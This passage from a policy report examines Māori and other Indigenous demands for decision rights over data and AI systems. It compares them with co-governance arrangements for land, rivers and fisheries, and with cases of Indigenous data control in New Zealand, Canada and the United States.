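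The best-known proposal is a Chief Māori Data Steward. Many workshop participants wanted this official to have equal rank with the Government Chief Data Steward, comparable funding and staff, and a work plan set by Māori. The steward could monitor agencies, hold them to account for breaches, and set expectations for private companies, including multinationals. Kukutai and colleagues present the post as an option and leave the government and Māori to work out its legal powers.

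They suspected that another official inside a department wouldn't be enough, and suggested that the most effective option might be an independent entity set up by statute, accountable to Māori and organised according to tikanga. One of their examples was the Māori Health Authority, which Parliament has since abolished.

Mandatory standards are the easiest to introduce because section 57 of the Public Service Act 2020 already provides for them. With a minister's approval, the official who leads a subject across government can set standards that the heads of agencies must apply. When Kukutai and colleagues wrote, four such data standards were in force, covering dates of birth, names, street addresses, and gender and sex. An official could in principle use the same power to require agencies to record consent before supplying Māori data for AI training.

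The other policy options include conditions in government contracts, audits and inspections, and a ban on sending certain data overseas. The Treasury could also consider an agency's compliance when it assesses a funding request. Governments often use this kind of leverage on their departments, and it might well change behaviour more than a statement of values would.

In the longer term, Kukutai and colleagues want a new statute to fully provide for Māori data sovereignty, and they cite the Whanganui River legislation as evidence that New Zealand can invent new legal forms. In the meantime, the Privacy Commissioner could use existing powers to issue a code that makes the Privacy Act's principles stricter for Māori information. Since the Act covers businesses as well as public agencies, the code could reach some private AI developers. But it would apply only to information about identifiable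 individuals, so it would do little to protect a language or traditional knowledge.

### What the government has put in place

None of these mechanisms appears to exist in the form Kukutai and colleagues wanted. There is no sign of a Chief Māori Data Steward or an independent Māori data authority, which fits West's finding that collective data rights are unenforceable. The legal power to set mandatory standards exists, but an agreed set of Māori data governance standards does not appear to.

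Some institutions have taken up parts of the agenda themselves. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) provides for a governance group, and the national museum Te Papa's *AI Governance Policy* (2025) recognises Māori data governance requirements. These policies are encouraging, but an institution can usually revise a policy it adopted voluntarily, and a people that wants to refuse a use of its data would have to deal with each institution separately.

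Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment User Guide* is meant to help agencies meet their commitments under the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary code. Its section on partnership with Māori goes some way towards the impact assessments in the Model. johnielb's white paper *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery* reports that no agency has published a completed assessment, and blames the lack of enforcement.

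The government's advice to agencies on generative AI, dns.govt.nz's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI*, lists the Model under "recommended reading", a status that is perhaps the best evidence that the concerns behind it were justified.

### From data to algorithms

Control over Māori data does not protect Māori from models developed without that data. For example, a face-recognition system trained entirely on photographs from overseas could misidentify Māori shoppers.

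*Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a wider rule, under which Māori laws and governance structures would apply to any algorithm that uses Māori data, and to any algorithm used on Māori or on environments in which Māori have rights and interests. The rule would cover the face-recognition system once a shop used it on Māori customers.

Brown and colleagues also define "algorithm" broadly, as the whole decision-making process around the software: who pays for it and why, what data goes in, how people interpret the results, what they decide, and who maintains the system afterwards. This definition avoids a familiar problem in which the developer blames the customer's use of a system and the customer blames the developer's model.

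They build on six principles that a Māori network had set out for data:

- *Rangatiratanga* (authority): Māori have the right to control an algorithm's development and use, including its motives, design, inputs, maintenance and deployment.
- *Whakapapa* (relationships): developers must be open about the system before anyone applies it, and clear about how it uses Māori data.
- *Whanaungatanga* (obligations): Māori can challenge an output or outcome, and developers must establish ways to obtain redress while they build the system.
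- *Kotahitanga* (collective benefit): Māori share in the benefits and take part in every stage of the work.
- *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity): any Māori community to which people apply an algorithm must give free, prior and informed consent to both its development and its use.
- *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship): Māori decide which inputs and outputs are restricted and which are open.

The right to redress is an important addition to the earlier data principles. If an algorithm wrongly marks a person as a fraud risk, that person needs someone to reverse the result, whatever the rules on storing the training data.

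As written, the right to control an algorithm is the strongest claim in any of these documents, because it would let Māori stop a system or change its purpose. Yet Brown and colleagues also write of a right to "participate" and of partnership with non-Māori developers, which could leave the final decision to the developer. They concede that the principles "may or may not increase meaningful Māori participation", but they expect the principles to give non-Māori developers some idea of how to apply algorithms to Māori communities.

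The consent principle is practical for a system aimed at one community. If a council wants to use an algorithm to manage a particular lake, it can work out which hapū to approach. The principle is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because anyone in the country can use it. The official classification covers more than 100 iwi and related groups, and Brown and colleagues give no rule for what happens if most of them agree and a few refuse. The iwi could appoint a common body, but the developer would have no right to appoint one for them.

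For systems already in use, Brown and colleagues propose a more concrete procedure. An investigator first measures any bias against Māori in the outputs, then uses the six principles to write questions about each part of the system and find where the bias came from. After someone fixes the system, the investigator measures again. Brown and colleagues consider this worthwhile but frustrating, since they would rather developers built in Māori values from the start. The procedure also depends on access to the system. An agency could let Māori investigators examine a formula it wrote itself, but a company might refuse to open up a commercial model.

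### The 2025 framework for AI

In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga released an AI governance framework that adds to the 2023 Model. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the trust urged government agencies to write it into their existing policies. Its safeguards include regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, transparent use of algorithms, and the ability to leave or change a system if prejudice or stereotyping appears.

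Te Kāhui Raraunga also recommended a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, an independent monitoring body, a single AI policy for the whole government, and an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the trust's lead technician and a co-author of the 2023 Model, told RNZ that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI.

The trust developed the 2025 framework independently, as johnielb notes in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*. The 2023 Model came out of a signed agreement, and officials from 16 agencies attended the workshops. The 2025 framework may be freer in what it recommends, but agencies have less reason to feel committed to it.

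The proposals differ in how much power they would give. A register lets people find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can object to it, but it gives them no power to stop the system. Monitoring can show that a system treats Māori unfairly. A monitor with a regulator's powers could then order the agency to suspend the system, while one that can only publish reports would have to rely on public embarrassment to make the agency act.

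The ability to leave or change a harmful system comes closest to a decision right. To use it, an agency would need a contract that lets it stop without a large penalty, and another way to provide the service. Changing the system would also require the supplier's cooperation, unless the agency holds the weights and can retrain them. But a Māori body would have a real say over deployment only if it could require the agency to leave, rather than just ask it to.

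### Training, deployment and correction

The table below shows when in an AI model's life cycle each demand would apply. In the table, "Model" means the 2023 Māori Data Governance Model, "algorithmic sovereignty" means the principles of Brown and colleagues, and "2025 framework" means Te Kāhui Raraunga's proposals on AI.

| Demand | Proposed in | Stage | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before use or reuse of data | Model | Training | Agencies would need agreement before supplying records |
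| Return of data, with deletion of copies | Model | Training | Agencies could not reuse the records later; models already trained would stay the same |
| Chief Māori Data Steward | Model | All three | Depends on whether the steward could give orders or only advice |
| Independent statutory body | Model | All three | Depends on the powers in its founding law |
| Mandatory standards | Model | All three | Heads of agencies would have to comply; private companies would not |
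| Procurement conditions | Model | All three | Suppliers would have to accept the terms to win a contract |
| Audits and inspections | Model | Deployment and correction | Could uncover breaches, but someone would still need the power to order a remedy |
| New legislation | Model | All three | Could bind private developers as well as agencies |
| Control of design, maintenance and deployment | Algorithmic sovereignty | All three | Māori could refuse or redirect a system, if the law recognised the right |
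| Consent to development and use | Algorithmic sovereignty | Training and deployment | Agreement to training would not count as agreement to release |
| Challenge to an output, with redress | Algorithmic sovereignty | Correction | Could reverse one decision without changing the model |
| Monitoring for bias | 2025 framework | Deployment | Would reveal harm after release |
| Public register | 2025 framework | Deployment | Would tell people which algorithms agencies use |
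| Independent monitor | 2025 framework | Deployment and correction | Depends on whether it could suspend a system |
| Ability to leave or change a system | 2025 framework | Correction | Could end the harm in one agency while other customers kept using the model |

The demands are most complete for the records that agencies hold and the systems they buy. They do much less to constrain a private company that collects Māori data from the web. *Māori Data and AI*, the government's guidance for business on data.govt.nz, tells companies that many Māori regard data as a taonga subject to Māori governance. It introduces basic concepts ahead of more detailed guidance and doesn't require companies to ask anyone's permission.

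Government contracts are probably the best tool available in the meantime, and Kukutai and colleagues intended the Model to cover AI products that agencies buy. An agency could refuse to buy a transcription service built on Whisper unless the supplier had Māori consent for the speech in its training data. The supplier would lose a customer, but the refusal would not stop OpenAI or anyone else from using the model.

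## Statutes that share authority over land, rivers and fisheries

New Zealand's data agreements require officials to listen to iwi leaders but leave the decision to the officials. For some land, rivers and fisheries, a statute, formal agreement or court order goes further and gives an Indigenous people a share in the decision. Five arrangements cover much of the range: the Waikato River Authority (2010), Te Urewera (2014) and the Whanganui River (2017) in New Zealand, Gwaii Haanas in Canada (1993), and salmon fishing in Washington State since a 1974 court ruling. The rule for resolving deadlocks is usually a better guide to who holds power than the number of seats each side has, though seats are easier to compare.

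### A board split four against four

Suppose a lake is governed by a board of eight, with four members from an iwi and four from the government. A company's permit to draw water from the lake runs out in June, and it has applied for a new one that would double the amount. The government's members vote for it and the iwi's members vote against it. The result then depends on the founding law's rule for ties.

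| Deadlock rule | What happens in July | Who can afford to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo continues | The company goes on taking the old amount | Both sides, up to a point: the iwi stops the increase but can't end the taking |
| The proposed action waits | The company takes nothing until the board agrees | The iwi |
| A minister decides | The company probably gets its permit, if the minister shares the view of the government's members | The government |

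The rule also affects the bargaining before the vote. Suppose the iwi's members offer to accept the doubled amount with strict limits in dry summers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the government's members rate the doubled amount without limits at 10, the doubled amount with limits at 6, the old amount at 4, and no water at 0.

Suppose the iwi makes an offer worth 6 to the other side. If the status quo continues in a deadlock, refusing the offer leaves the other side with 4, so they should accept it. If the proposed action waits, refusing leaves them with 0, and the iwi could ask for much stricter limits. If a minister decides, and the other side sees a 90 per cent chance of a permit without limits, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of an outright refusal, worth 0, then holding out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and they will turn the offer down. The iwi has four seats in all three cases, but they give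 it very little bargaining power when the minister decides.

A power to block is also most useful to those who want things to stay as they are. If the iwi proposed a ban on powerboats and the government's members refused, the boats would stay on the lake under either of the first two rules. A people that wants to restore a polluted river needs some way to make others act.

### How Te Urewera's board decides

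Te Urewera is a forested part of the North Island and the homeland of the Tūhoe iwi. The Crown made it a national park in the 1950s. The *Te Urewera Act 2014* (New Zealand Legislation, 2014) ended both its park status and the Crown's ownership of the land. Te Urewera now owns itself, as a legal entity with the rights and duties of a person, and a board acts in its name. Nobody can sell or mortgage the land, and only Parliament can remove any of it from Te Urewera.

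For the first three years, Tūhoe and the Crown appointed four members each. Since 2017 the board has had nine members. The trustees of Te Uru Taumatua, Tūhoe's governing trust, appoint six, and the Minister of Conservation appoints three. The chair must be one of the Tūhoe appointees.

The board has to try for unanimity on its most important decisions, such as approving the management plan, making bylaws or recommending that land be added. If the chair thinks unanimity is impracticable, the board tries for consensus, which the Act defines as no member present formally recording a dissent. The chair can bring in a mediator at any point. If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, which passes only with the support of at least 80 per cent of the members present and voting, including at least two of the minister's appointees.

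When all nine members vote, a proposal needs eight votes to reach 80 per cent. Tūhoe's six members therefore need the votes of two of the three government appointees, and any two members can block a proposal. Two members could also block a proposal when the board had eight members, because passing one took seven votes. Tūhoe's larger majority gave it less extra power than it appears to, since its members still cannot pass anything alone. Their main advantage is the chair, who alone decides when discussion ends and voting starts but has no casting vote.

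The voting clause doesn't refer a failed vote to a minister or an arbitrator. What happens next depends on the subject, and the Act contains all three of the rules in the lake example:

- *The status quo continues.* Until the board approved its own management plan, the national park plan of 2003 stayed in force wherever it was consistent with the Act's purpose and principles.
- *The proposed action waits.* Nobody may farm, build a road or run a business in Te Urewera without the board's authorisation, so an applicant gets nothing from a split board.
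- *A minister decides.* The Minister of Conservation can approve the release of an organism to control pests, after consulting the board and considering its views. The minister can't approve a release that is inconsistent with the board's management plan, however.

The board can therefore approve the plan, make bylaws, and grant hunting permits and business leases without a minister. It also takes the minister's place when a mining company seeks access to the land. Local councils keep their existing statutory powers.

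The board's financial position is weaker. Te Uru Taumatua and the Department of Conservation split the board's own costs equally unless they agree otherwise. Managing the forest costs far more than running the board, and the Act leaves the amount of that funding "solely at the discretion" of whoever provides it. The managers have to carry out the board's plans only as far as the funding allows, so a government that lost a vote on pest control could still decline to pay for the work.

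Tūhoe are not the only iwi with ties to the area. The New Zealand Government's *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana* (2026) announced a settlement with an iwi centred on Lake Waikaremoana. The settlement adds about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera and provides $24 million in financial and commercial redress. The 2014 Act requires the board to provide appropriately for the relationships of iwi and hapū with Te Urewera when it makes decisions, but reserves the board's seats for appointees of Tūhoe's trust and the minister.

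### The burning of the huts

The arrangement broke down one level below the board. Each year the chief executive of Te Uru Taumatua and the Director-General of the Department of Conservation must prepare an operational plan that sets out the coming year's work and who will do it. In effect each has one of two votes, and the section that gives them this duty names nobody to settle a disagreement. They disagreed, and Te Urewera had no approved plan for 2021/22 or 2022/23, according to the law firm Franks Ogilvie's *Case brief* (2025). The Crown kept residual powers over its own property when there was no plan, so the deadlock constrained it less than Te Uru Taumatua.

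The Department of Conservation owned a network of 53 huts in Te Urewera, which hunters, walkers and conservation workers used. Many Tūhoe regarded the huts as symbols of the period when the Crown ran their homeland without them. The board decided to remove huts, and the Director-General supported the decision. In October 2022, Te Uru Taumatua had 29 of them burned down.

Wharenui Tuna, a Tūhoe man who had used the huts since childhood, asked the High Court to intervene. He told the court that Te Uru Taumatua had made the decision under general business at the end of a meeting in May, and that his district's representative had abstained because nobody had given notice of it (Waatea News, *Court stops burning of Urewera huts*, 2022). In November the court ordered a halt to the burning. Someone burned about ten more huts anyway. Te Uru Taumatua denied responsibility, and the police investigated.

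In December 2023 the court ruled in Tuna's favour on nearly every point. RNZ's *Demolitions of Te Urewera huts found to be unlawful* (2023) lists findings against all three bodies. Te Uru Taumatua had demolished the huts without an operational plan, and both it and the Director-General had failed to prepare one for two years. The board and the department then tried to authorise the demolition after the fact by adopting a plan more than a year after the relevant year had ended. The court called this "a striking example of reviewable error" by the Director-General.

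The judge rejected the Crown's argument that the principles in section 5 of the Act were only aspirations, because people exercising powers under the Act "must" act on them as far as possible. The board and Te Uru Taumatua had failed to do so for native ecosystems, public access, and Tūhoetanga, or Tūhoe culture and identity. A Tūhoe man used the settlement law to establish that his own iwi's authority had neglected Tūhoe culture. Franks Ogilvie's brief adds that the court would have given the bodies considerable leeway if they had tried to justify the demolition under those principles, but none of them did.

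The judge said that demolition itself could have been lawful. According to the Gisborne Herald's *Judge rules Urewera hut destruction decision-making process unlawful* (2023), he also found it significant that there was still no documented plan to replace the accommodation more than a year after the decision. Conservation staff had been the only users of nine of the huts. Ani Assen, a pest-control contractor with 14 years' experience in Te Urewera, testified that Te Uru Taumatua had ended her contract because trappers no longer had anywhere to stay. She predicted a forest with "very, very few birds left". Her testimony is good evidence that trapping work was lost, but it doesn't show what happened to the birds.

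Whether a shared body must consult outsiders can depend on a single clause in a statute. The court rejected Tuna's argument on consultation, holding that the board and Te Uru Taumatua had no duty to consult before deciding, partly because Parliament had expressly required consultation on other matters in the Act. But in a judgment published by the Ministry of Justice, the Court of Appeal ruled against another shared body, the Tūpuna Maunga Authority, which governs Auckland's volcanic hills. It found that the Authority had decided to fell trees without the public consultation that the law required.

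In 2024 the court declared the decisions unlawful but declined to grant "more onerous" relief. By then the parties had agreed on a valid operational plan that included finishing the removal of the huts. Scoop's *Te Urewera Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution*, which carries the board and Tūhoe's statement, quotes Tāmati Kruger, chair of Te Uru Taumatua. Kruger had also chaired the board when it made the original decision, so the same person led both the managers and the body meant to supervise them.

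The case offers some reassurance that an ordinary member of the iwi can hold a shared body to account under the law. But Tuna could only make the body follow the procedure. The court order protected some huts for a while, but others had already burned.

### A review that nobody finished

Parliament anticipated that the arrangement might need adjustment. The Act required an independent review, starting after five years, of the board's functioning, voting rule and funding. The minister would present the results to Parliament.

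The Department of Conservation (2026) told a member of the public that a review began in 2019–20 but was never completed. The minister and the chair of Te Uru Taumatua's trustees had to appoint the reviewer jointly. Later reviews require their agreement, so the people whose work would be reviewed control whether another one happens. They had not agreed to one for 2025–26. A completed review might have identified the problems with annual plans before they ended in court.

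The department and Te Uru Taumatua now draft the plan together each year and submit it to the board. A committee of senior officials and Tūhoe representatives meets monthly to monitor the work, and a board of chief executives above it meets about every two months. The parties can raise disagreements early at these meetings, though the statutory roles haven't changed.

### Four ways to share a river or a fishery

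The other four arrangements divide authority differently. In the table, "route to court" means the legal action a people or its representatives can take if the other side ignores the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Seats | When the sides disagree | Money | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waikato River Authority | Five members from river iwi, five appointed by the Crown | Councils, inquiry boards or courts decide on permits, applying the river strategy | Crown payments of $210 million over 30 years for clean-up work | Challenge to plans and permits |
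| Whanganui River | Two guardians, one nominated by iwi and one by the Crown | Neither guardian can outvote the other; councils still decide on permits | A Crown contribution of $30 million to a fund for the river | The guardians can sue in the river's name |
| Gwaii Haanas | Equal numbers from the Haida Nation and Canada | The decision waits while the two governments try to agree | Mainly the federal parks agency | The Haida can sue Canada |
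| Washington salmon | No single board; the state and the treaty tribes negotiate | Either can go back to the federal court | State, tribal and federal budgets | The 1974 case remains open |

*Waikato.* The background to New Zealand Legislation's *Waikato-Tainui Raupatu Claims (Waikato River) Settlement Act 2010* records that the Crown, after confiscating Māori land in the 1860s, took control of the Waikato River and excluded Waikato-Tainui from decisions about it. The Act returned influence mainly through a document, the vision and strategy for the river. Waikato District Council's *Waikato and Waipa River settlements* says this document is deemed part of the regional policy statement, which guides the councils' plans. The iwi and the other authority members therefore have more influence over the rules than over individual decisions.

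The Waikato River Authority could not block an application by Auckland's water company, Watercare, to take more water from the river. The authority opposed it, but a specially appointed Board of Inquiry allowed the company to take up to 300 million litres a day for 20 years. The board had to apply a standard that iwi had helped to write, and it required users of the river to provide "betterment", which means leaving the river better off. The authority's iwi co-chair was disappointed by the approval but welcomed that condition, in a statement on Scoop.

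*River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection* (Husband, 2026) reports that river iwi succeeded in the Environment Court under the same vision and strategy, strengthening protection for the Waikato and its tributary, the Waipā. An authority with no general veto may therefore achieve a lot if its document binds the decision-makers.

The Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 made the Whanganui River a legal person and transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to it. Two guardians speak and act for the river. The Act created no ownership of the water, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts some of the headwaters under permits that predate the settlement. Councils must give weight to the river's status when they consider new permits, but they make the decision and don't need the guardians' consent.

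Gwaii Haanas, a group of islands off British Columbia, has the clearest rule of shared consent. In their 1993 agreement, Canada and the Haida Nation set out their conflicting ownership claims side by side but agreed to manage the islands together. Their joint board works by consensus. If its members can't agree, the decision is put on hold and goes to the two governments, which must try in good faith to settle it, and neither side's cabinet is supposed to do so alone.

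A federal minister can still act outside the board's remit. In 2015 Canada's fisheries minister planned to reopen commercial herring fishing around the islands, and the Haida went to the Federal Court. The court granted an injunction that stopped the fishery for that season, and held that the existing agreements increased the minister's duty to accommodate the Haida. As the Te Urewera case illustrates, an injunction before an action is far more useful than a declaration afterwards.

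### Half the salmon

Washington's arrangement rests on treaties from 1854 and 1855, in which tribes gave up land but kept the right to fish at their accustomed places "in common with" settlers. The state spent decades arresting people who used that right. In 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled that "in common with" entitled the tribes to take up to half of the harvestable fish that would pass those places, and that they could regulate their own members' fishing. The Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979.

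A right to a share of the catch is easier to enforce than a seat on a board. Each year biologists from the state and the tribes forecast the runs and estimate how many fish can be caught without harming the stock. If the estimate for one run is 100,000, the tribes can take up to 50,000. State officials can argue about the estimate, but they can no longer allow other boats to take nearly all the fish.

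The tribal share of the salmon harvest rose from about 5 per cent before the ruling to about half by the mid-1980s. The ruling almost certainly caused this increase, even though the comparison has no control group, because the court ordered the new split and supervised it directly. When state agencies would not comply, the court took over regulation of the fishery for a time. The ruling's effect on the number of fish is much harder to judge, and half of a shrinking run could still leave a tribe with very little. The federal government listed Puget Sound Chinook salmon as threatened in 1999, after long damage from logging, dams, farming and overfishing.

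The tribes eventually went to court over the habitat too. They argued that the state was breaching the treaties because its culverts, the pipes that carry streams under highways, blocked salmon from reaching their spawning grounds. The lower courts ordered the state to replace the culverts. In 2018 the Supreme Court split four to four, with one justice not taking part. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place, whichever side it favors, so the tribes won without a majority.

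The annual negotiations have a deadlock rule that nobody designed. Federal officials must approve the fishing seasons because some of the salmon belong to a protected species, and they normally rely on a plan agreed by the state and tribes. In 2016, forecasts for coho salmon were very poor and the parties missed their deadline. The state closed its salmon fisheries in Puget Sound for several weeks, until the two sides reached a deal. Both risk losing fishing time if they delay when the fish are about to arrive, which gives them a strong reason to compromise.

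### Whether governments keep their settlement promises

A good deadlock rule is of limited use if officials don't carry out what the parties have agreed. Te Puni Kōkiri, New Zealand's ministry for Māori development, tracks whether officials across government do so. Its *Whole of System (Core Crown) Report on Treaty Settlement Delivery 2025* (2025) covers 78 settlements and counts 14,751 status reports from 27 agencies.

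| Status | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6,411 | 8,521 |
| On track | 4,819 | 3,762 |
| Delivery issues | 715 | 519 |
| Not yet triggered | 2,649 | 1,949 |

On these figures, the share that was complete or on track rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent, and the share with delivery issues fell from 4.9 to 3.5 per cent. But agencies grade themselves, and nobody has independently verified the grades. About a third of commitments involve more than one agency, and each agency's report counts separately. A simple task, such as sending a letter of introduction, also counts as much as a commitment that takes years of work with an iwi.

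The problems are concentrated in the commitments most relevant to shared authority. Of the 519 delivery issues, 186 concern relationships between iwi and the Crown, such as unsigned agreements. Another 99 concern arrangements for iwi to take part in decisions about natural resources, down from 127 a year earlier. Some of the problems have basic causes, such as agencies losing agreements they had signed or never arranging a second meeting.

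Even 99 may be an undercount. The database records commitments in settlement deeds and legislation, but Te Puni Kōkiri acknowledges that it doesn't capture co-governance or co-management arrangements as such, or what the parties agree later. Local councils are responsible for much of the work on rivers but don't have to report, so a council could ignore a river board for a year without affecting the headline figure.

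For the first time, officials also gathered the views of the iwi organisations that manage settlements. They examined interviews and documents for 24 organisations, which covered 31 per cent of the settlements in the database but included none from the South Island. Some organisations saw good progress, while others questioned the reported success rates and said they had to remind agencies repeatedly or even go to court. One said the Crown would get an "F" for honouring the intent of its settlement. About a third worried about government reforms, and the repeal of other co-governance laws suggests their concern was justified.

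The two sets of evidence are compatible, because an agency can truthfully mark a land transfer as complete while the iwi is still waiting for a reply to its letters. But the difference between them is a reason to be sceptical of any record of shared decisions that only one party keeps.

### What a river has that a model lacks

All five arrangements depend on physical control of something that exists in one place. If Te Urewera's board refuses a lease for a hotel, the company can't get the same land elsewhere. A water company has to put its pipe in the river, where an inspector can see it. But a software company that fails to get recordings from one archive may find copies elsewhere, and once it publishes a model, anyone can run it in a country where the refusal has no legal force. The five cases can't show whether a decision right would still work when the thing it covers can be copied and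 used elsewhere, even with a well-written deadlock rule.

Some AI decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are also harder to reverse than most decisions about land and fisheries. Permits expire and salmon return every year, so the parties to a bad decision usually get another chance to bargain. The burned huts were an exception and are closer to the AI case, because the court's declaration came too late for most of them.

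The parties also had to keep dealing with each other. Tūhoe and the Crown can't move away from Te Urewera, and Washington's tribes and state officials have to share the same fish runs next season, so they have reason to repair the relationship after a failure. An AI company could instead respond to an unwelcome refusal by leaving the market.

The salmon fishery is the closest test of the problem of distance, because salmon migrate. Fishing boats in Canada and Alaska catch many of the fish before they reach Washington, and Judge Boldt had no power over Canadian boats. The United States and Canada had to negotiate the Pacific Salmon Treaty in 1985 to limit each other's catches. The treaty tribes got a voting seat in the American delegation to the agreement's commission, and under American law the delegation can't make a decision if any voting member dissents.

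## Case reports of Indigenous control over data

Anyone who gets hold of a dataset can copy it and take it elsewhere, so a decision right over data is a closer test for AI than a right over a river or forest. First Nations and iwi control some uses of data about their people. Well-documented failures involve blood samples in Arizona, federal health data in the United States and two New Zealand censuses.

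### A survey that First Nations run

In 1994 the Canadian government launched three large national surveys that left out people living on reserves. First Nations leaders responded with their own, the First Nations Regional Health Survey, and drew up OCAP for it. The survey had a pilot in 1997 and has since completed three full rounds.

| Round | Communities | Completed surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 238 | 22,602 |
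| 2008–10 | 216 | 21,757 |
| 2015–16 | 253 | 23,764 |

The First Nations Information Governance Centre and its regional partners write the survey questions, and people from the communities do much of the interviewing. Each First Nation approves the release of results about itself, the regional organisation approves the release of regional results, and the national centre approves the release of national figures. The federal government has paid for much of the work but doesn't hold the survey responses.

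Communities can decline to take part, so fairly steady participation over more than a decade suggests they trust the arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the results improved anyone's health. The survey also covers only reserves and northern communities, which leaves out the many First Nations people who live in cities.

It matters who decides what data to collect, as well as who controls it afterwards. The Tucson Indian Center has served Native Americans in the Arizona city since 1963 and collects its own records. Yet *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (Baysa, Lopez and Fred, 2026) reports that for years nearly all of the center's data was collected to answer questions set by others. An organisation in that position has possession of its data, in OCAP's sense, but little say over what the data covers.

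### Health records that somebody else holds

ICES, a research institute in Ontario, holds health records for nearly everyone in the province and can lawfully use them without asking each patient. The records don't reliably show who is First Nations, so ICES needed to link them to the federal register of people with Indian status.

The Chiefs of Ontario, which represents 133 First Nations, signed a data governance agreement with ICES in 2012. Researchers need approval from both a First Nations committee and ICES to use the linked records. If the committee refuses, the project doesn't go ahead, so a deadlock favours First Nations. The partners have since used the data to publish studies of diabetes in First Nations communities.

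The agreement shows that a people can get a working decision right over records it doesn't possess, if the holder needs its cooperation. But the committee's approval covers only research that identifies First Nations people. It wouldn't cover a study of all Ontario patients with diabetes or an AI model trained on the whole province's records, though both would include First Nations patients without singling them out.

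### Blood samples at Arizona State University

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon, had very high rates of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from more than 100 of them. Members of the tribe understood that the samples were for diabetes research, but the consent form referred more broadly to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders.

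Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research was particularly offensive because it contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. The Havasupai learned of this in 2003, when a tribal member attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. They banned the university's researchers from the reservation and went to court the next year.

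A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the remaining samples. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the original consent covered the later studies.

Two of the four questions about any decision right had no agreed answer: which decisions the consent covered, and who held the right. The second was disputed because individuals had signed the consent forms, but the migration research was about the whole people. The university could return the blood, but it couldn't withdraw what other scientists had learned from it. A developer that returned recordings after training a model on them would leave a community in much the same position.

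### A legal right that some officials didn't recognise

Twelve tribal epidemiology centres track disease in American Indian and Alaska Native communities. Congress required their creation in 1992, and in 2010 it directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to give them access to the department's data. On paper this is a stronger right than anything in OCAP or the New Zealand data agreements, because a federal statute requires the data's holder to provide access.

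In *Tribal Epidemiology Centers* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the right worked in practice. GAO interviewed officials from all 12 centres. Officials from seven said that some staff at two HHS agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Indian Health Service, did not recognise that the law required them to share data. Seven centres also reported delays, some of more than a year.

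The pandemic made the gaps serious. In the first half of 2020, the covid infection rate among American Indians and Alaska Natives in 23 states was 3.5 times the rate among non-Hispanic white people. Yet KFF Health News' *Native American Public Health Officials Are Stuck in Data Blind Spot* reported that by November 2021 only half the centres said they had the department's vaccination data, although ten had at least some CDC covid data. Government Executive (2022) reported that at least four centres had trouble getting patient data from the Indian Health Service.

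The two agencies did not refuse every request, but for a centre trying to follow an outbreak, a year's delay is not much better than a refusal. The agencies had no written procedure for handling requests and told the auditors they didn't need one, because requests were infrequent and they believed they had met them. Access therefore varied between centres and could depend on whether an official knew the law.

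The statute made clear who held the right, but HHS had never specified which data it covered. A centre whose request stalled also had no set procedure for resolving the disagreement.

The audit did prompt changes. HHS consulted tribal leaders in 2022, in online sessions that it says drew close to 200 participants. The CDC issued guidance that December, including a rule that staff acknowledge requests within 24 business hours. The Indian Health Service followed in January 2024, and HHS adopted a department-wide policy in December 2024, more than 14 years after Congress created the right. GAO has closed all five of its recommendations as implemented. Their closure is good evidence that the policies exist, but weaker evidence that the centres now get their data on time.

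### The 2018 census and Te Whata

New Zealand's 2018 census missed more than 30 per cent of Māori, so the government did not collect data that iwi needed. Stats NZ had sent out too few field workers and paper forms, according to the background in RDC Group's *Independent Investigation and Assurance Review of Allegations of Misuse of 2023 Census* (2025). So many people's iwi affiliations were missing that in April 2019 the agency said it could not produce official iwi counts.

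An independent review that August criticised how Stats NZ had dealt with Māori. Stats NZ's chief executive, Liz Macpherson, announced her resignation the day the review came out. The Data Iwi Leaders Group responded in Scoop's *Iwi forging closer relationship with Stats NZ*, where its spokesperson, Rahui Papa, called the census "a big setback for Māori data" and concluded that iwi could not afford to rely on a single source.

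Iwi had no recognised power to make decisions about how Stats NZ ran the census, and no adequate remedy when it failed. Macpherson's resignation held somebody to account, but iwi still lacked data such as the number of their members who needed housing. The failure gave iwi leaders more influence, and they signed the Mana Ōrite agreement with Stats NZ two months after the review.

That relationship led to Te Whata, a data platform that the iwi leaders' trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, developed with support from Stats NZ. In September 2024 it published 2023 census data on individuals and dwellings, broken down by Māori descent and iwi affiliation. This was the second joint release of data from that census, according to Stats NZ's *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata*. Iwi can also request customised data through a separate service.

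Te Whata gives iwi far better access to data than they had after 2018, and a say in how the public sees the figures. But the figures come from the census, which Stats NZ runs. If the agency stopped supplying data, the trust could keep the website open but couldn't conduct its own census.

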